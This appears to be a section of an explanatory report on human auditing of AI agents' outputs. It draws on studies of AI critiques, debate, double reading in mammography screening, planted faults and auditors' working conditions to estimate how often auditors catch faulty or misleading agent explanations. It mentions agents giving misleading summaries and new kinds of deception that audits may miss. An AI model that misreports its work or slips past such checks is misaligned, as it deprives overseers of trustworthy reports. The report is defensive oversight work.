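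A summary that concentrates on how a session ended could miss the original mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically appeared about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A screen could search for such contradictions and show an auditor the two conflicting passages. However, a Claude model did the annotation. The study also covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions.

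### Critiques that help people find errors

A model can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to a person. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes early work in which people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people alone.

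In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and concluded that some of the advantage probably came from people knowing things that the model didn't. They then gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This produced no overall advantage but improved accuracy when the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help. In a second experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

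Debates between two AI models have helped people judge claims more accurately than advice from a single model has. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported this result for claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

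The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction. When weaker models replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

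The closest test to an audit is in *ExCritique* (2026), which describes a tool that helps people find problems in AI-written explanations. In a controlled study, participants identified more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short session. Part of the increase could be because the tool made people more willing to flag explanations.

AI critiques can also raise more problems without helping people find more of the serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to more of the minor problems, but the developers found no more of the serious ones and saved no time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar weakness from a large AI conference. Authors and reviewers rated the AI's reviews above human ones for technical accuracy, but the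 AI had trouble judging which problems mattered most, and its reviews were longer than people wanted. An audit team that tries critiques should therefore count serious faults separately, and also count the time auditors spend reading and dismissing minor ones.

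## Second readers, planted faults and working conditions

An auditor can read a faulty explanation and miss the fault. To reduce these misses, a team can have a second person read the same item, plant known faults to keep auditors alert, or change auditors' hours and duties. The evidence is strongest for second readers, and there is almost none for some popular advice on working conditions.

### Two blind reads

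In double reading, two people judge the same item without seeing each other's verdict. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes its use at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where a verdict stands if both radiologists agree and a third radiologist decides if they don't.

Other programmes follow up whatever either reader flags. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied one such programme in the southern Netherlands, where 13 radiologists double-read 99,013 mammograms (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018).

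| | First reader alone | Both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for tests | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 2,842 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 21.0% | 19.7% |

The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms. A single reader could also have found more cancers by recalling more women. Two years of follow-up brought the known cancers to 866, so the first reader had caught 71% of them, with a d′ of about 2.5. With that d′, a single reader who recalled as many healthy women as the pair did would have caught about 74%. The pair caught 81%, so recalling more women explains only part of the second reader's contribution.

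Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody else would check the scan. The first reader's 71% may therefore be a poor guide to how well one person would do alone.

### Why the second reader adds less than expected

A reader with hit rate h misses a share 1 − h of faults. If two readers make their mistakes independently, both miss a share (1 − h)², so

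combined hit rate = 1 − (1 − h)²

For h = 71%, that is 92%. The Dutch pairs fell well short because the second reader found only 82 (33%) of the 250 cancers the first had missed.

Shared blind spots could explain the gap. Suppose that only a share v of the cancers were visible at all, and that each reader independently caught a visible one with probability q. Then

one reader: vq = 0.711

two readers: v[1 − (1 − q)²] = 0.806

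Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2 − q = 1.133, so q is about 87% and v about 82%. On these figures, two readers found nearly every visible cancer, and a third would have added only about 11. Dividing cancers into visible and invisible is too simple, since some are just harder to see than others, and some of those found later may not have been there at the time. The readers were also not fully independent, because both could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman.

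Two auditors who read the same polished report are likely to miss the same omission. Giving one of them the report and the other the log might make their mistakes less alike, but I know of no experiment that has tested this.

The rule for combining verdicts matters more when readers are weak. The next table uses the hit rate and false alarm rate of the crowd workers who looked for missing steps, and assumes all readers judge independently.

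| Rule | Faults flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 39% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Flag if either reader flags | 63% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Flag if both readers flag | 16% | 2% | 1.0 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 34% | 6% | 1.1 |

Adding a third reader and taking the majority vote produces the best d′ but a lower hit rate than one reader working alone. The hit rate drops whenever readers each catch fewer than half of the faults, because the majority then usually passes a faulty item. A team with such auditors should investigate anything that either of two readers flags and accept the extra false alarms.

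Double reading also uses time that could go to unread items. If a share p of items is faulty and the hit rate is h, reading a fresh item catches a fault with probability ph, while a second read catches a missed fault with probability p(1 − h)h. At a hit rate of 39.4%, a second read is therefore at best 61% as productive as a fresh one. In the Dutch series it was 13% as productive (82 / 616). Unless a missed fault would be unusually serious, a second read is worthwhile only when the item is at least about 1.7 to 7.5 times as likely to be faulty as the next unread one.

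### When AI replaces one of the readers

Software can supply the second verdict without using an auditor's time, but someone has to resolve its disagreements with the first. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, counted these disagreements at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the other verdicts. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's marks and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

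| Initial readers | Scans sent for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI raised the number of discussions by 21%, but the discussions removed so many false alarms that recalls fell by 4%. The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged and missed 23 that at least one of them had, so it missed different cancers than they did. The trial's results did not yet include cancers that all three readers missed. The AI's maker reimbursed the hospital's costs. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that Dembrower told a 2024 conference of the same pattern of more flags and fewer recalls in a real-world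 setting where AI had fully replaced one reader.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with a Google system's. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to settle the cases that needed it. Screen readings fell by half at both centres. The number of cases to settle rose by 142% at the centre that normally reviewed only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that already reviewed every recall. If settling a case takes five times as long as a single reading, the centres would still have saved 36% and 44% of reading time.

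The final hit rate hardly changed, at 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months later. Before the pairs' review, one reader with AI had flagged about a third of the cancers found between screenings or at the next round, roughly twice as many as two human readers. After the review, only about 8% of these cancers were still marked for recall, compared with just under 6% for two human readers.

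The pairs had overruled 93 correct AI recalls. They had reason to be sceptical, since they also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. An audit could lose good flags in the same way. If a model correctly flags a trace as suspicious but points to the wrong sentence, the person settling the case may dismiss the flag.

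Other results also suggest that AI moves some of the work from reading to settling disagreements:

- *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) estimated that AI as second reader would cut initial human reads by 46.4% and raise the reads needed for disputed cases by 60.3%. Total reading time would fall by 32.1%.
- In the Strasbourg experiment, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers disagreed with 7% of first verdicts from radiologists and 20% of those from AI.
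- Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies. Where AI replaced a reader, cancer detection stayed level, with no clear change in recalls. Most of the studies were simulations on past scans.

This is practical for radiologists because they disagree about few scans. Two auditors who each wrongly flag 15.5% of sound items, independently of each other, would disagree on 26% of them (2 × 0.155 × 0.845). Replacing one auditor with a model that has the same false alarm rate would produce as many disagreements. An AI second reader would save little time unless both its false alarm rate and the auditor's were much lower.

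### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have long used a different method, Threat Image Projection, to keep screeners alert. It adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection rose at airports that adopted the system and that screeners found the work more engaging. However, detailed performance data are secret, and those airports may have differed from others in other ways.

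Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. They scattered 50 extra displays among these, each containing a T, and after each answer showed people where it was. People found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no rise in false alarms. Putting the extra displays in one block, with a T in half of them, worked about as well.

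The benefit depended on which letters the researchers planted. In the second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. The more often a letter was planted, the more people improved at finding it.

Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the result. Either way, they inspected about 17 of the 24 items before giving up.

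In the last experiment, 80% of the planted letters were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Planting helped even without feedback, probably because it made the target seem more common. Feedback may still be worth giving, since people who received it did better overall and only they improved on the less frequently planted letter.

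An audit team that plants only false claims about tests might therefore teach its auditors to check claims about tests. Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a variety of weapons would help screeners find weapons in general. Experiments with letters on a screen also can't show whether planting a variety of faults would help auditors find faults in explanations in general.

### Planting faults instead of reading twice

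Chen and Howe compared the two methods at the same workload. In one, two students searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, a single student searched each image, which freed enough time to add many images with planted targets. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Other students then checked the results. The searchers knew about the planted targets, as professional auditors presumably would.

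When the targets were letters, planting probably raised both hits and false alarms, and the evidence that it improved d′ was weak. The second experiment used fuzzy discs, which looked more like tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. Planting again raised the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

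The experiments had only seven pairs of searchers each, so they could have missed a modest gain. Planted targets may still be useful, since one searcher with them found at least as many real targets as two searchers without them, though with more false alarms.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Becker's letters were so distinct that people almost never raised a false alarm, so being readier to flag did them no harm. With so few false alarms, Becker and colleagues also couldn't calculate d′. Chen and Howe's discs, by contrast, were ambiguous. I expect planted faults to help auditors catch clear contradictions between a report and its log, but to produce many more false alarms when auditors must judge whether a summary is "misleading".

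The evidence on whether second readers reduce the low-prevalence effect is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which pairs reduced it and another in which they didn't.

### What a planted fault can measure

Planted faults are more useful for measurement because the correct answers are known in advance, which they aren't in an ordinary audit. The share of planted faults that the auditor catches can go directly into the formula for what we can conclude from a random sample in which the auditor found no faults.

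Planted faults can also show which auditors are better, even if the team plants faults more often than they occur. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for targets that appeared half the time and then for targets that appeared 10% of the time, or the reverse. Scores on the two correlated at 0.67, but the average score, hits minus false alarms, was 0.56 with common targets and 0.40 with rare ones. A test full of planted faults will probably rank auditors fairly well but overstate how well they all perform when faults are rare.

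Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed planted fault as a trigger for a break, a change of task or retraining. That would suit a reviewer who normally catches nearly everything. An auditor with a hit rate of 39.4% misses about three planted faults in five even when alert, so a single miss is almost no evidence of fatigue. The team would have to track the hit rate over many planted faults.

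The largest weakness of planting faults is that a team can plant only the faults it has thought of. If auditors catch 60% of planted faults but 20% of real ones, then after a clean sample the true upper limit on the fault rate is three times what the team calculates. Planted arithmetic slips can't show how auditors would handle a new kind of deception, and Becker's second experiment gives little reason to expect that practice on such slips would carry over.

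### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

Advice about auditors' working conditions mixes measures that researchers have tested with others that only sound sensible.

| Measure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Breaks | Trials and work records, with mixed results |
| Sessions of about two hours | One experiment with speech raters |
| Rotation between tasks | Judgement |
| Regular practice without AI | Judgement |
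| Keeping auditors separate from those who gain by approval | Judgement |

Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's laboratory but did not detectably help English mammogram readers find more cancer. Ling's experiment is the best guide to session length, and it favoured two-hour sessions. The English trial of reading order gives no reason to make sessions much shorter, at least for images.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend the other three measures in their position paper. They would rotate people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI help, to prevent fatigue and uncritical acceptance. They don't weigh the drawback that an auditor who moves to another system has to learn what its normal logs look like.

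They argue for unaided practice because an organization can end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to check it. Palod's experiment gives this some indirect support, since knowing the subject seemed to matter more than seeing the AI's reasoning. But it doesn't show how much practice people need to maintain that knowledge.

I think separating roles needs the least evidence to justify. An engineer whose product ships once the audit is finished has a reason to pass a doubtful explanation, whether or not anyone has measured how often engineers do so. But people with no stake in approval often know the system least, and software firms have good reason for giving most reviews to people who already know the code. A team could let insiders explain the system while outsiders decide what counts as a fault.

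Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing output targets and tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn it into a performance score, which would give auditors a reason to leave pages open longer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, will require some of this vigilance. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override or disregard what it does. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

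The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Organizations have until those dates to find out what their overseers can catch.

### One auditor's week

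Suppose that an auditor has 20 attentive hours a week, in two-hour sessions, and checks 500-word explanations at five minutes each. Writing up a flag takes another 15 minutes. The hit rate is 39.4%, the false alarm rate 15.5%, and one explanation in 1,000 is faulty. The team also has the excellent screen from the earlier example, so 8.3% of the items it flags are faulty. The auditor could then divide 150 items like this:

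| Use | Items | Reading time | Real faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items flagged by the screen | 80 | 6 h 40 min | 2.6 |
| Random sample of everything | 35 | 2 h 55 min | 0.01 |
| Second reads of screened items | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 0.4 new ones at most |
| Planted faults | 15 | 1 h 15 min | – |

Reading takes 12.5 hours, and writing up the auditor's flags on real items, about 23 of them, takes almost six more. Planted faults need no write-up if the auditor learns about them right after giving a verdict. Nearly two hours remain for this feedback and some practice without AI.

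The team finds about three real faults in the week. It would find nearly five if it spent all 150 readings on screened items, although the extra flags would also take longer to write up. The team gives up the extra faults to learn things it can't learn from screened items.

The random sample covers what the screen passes, and because nearly all of that is sound, the sample also shows how often the auditor raises false alarms. The sample builds up slowly, so six auditors on this schedule would need almost four weeks without finding a fault to conclude that the fault rate is below 1 in 100, and about 36 weeks to conclude that it is below 1 in 1,000.

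One week of planted faults is also too little to judge an auditor. One who catches six of 15 could have a true hit rate of about 20% to 64%. After seven weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 31% and 50%.

All 150 items should go into one shuffled queue with no labels. If auditors knew which items came from the random sample, they would expect those to be sound and might skim them. About one item in six in the mixed queue is faulty, so auditors have reason to read each one carefully. Their detection rate on the planted faults is then more likely to match their detection rate on faults in the other items.

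The split depends heavily on how good the screen is. If it were as weak as Park's AI judge, only 0.4% of screened items would be faulty, and the 80 readings would yield one fault every eight weeks. Second reads of those items would be hard to justify, except where a single missed fault could do serious harm. The team would do better to spend that time improving the screen.
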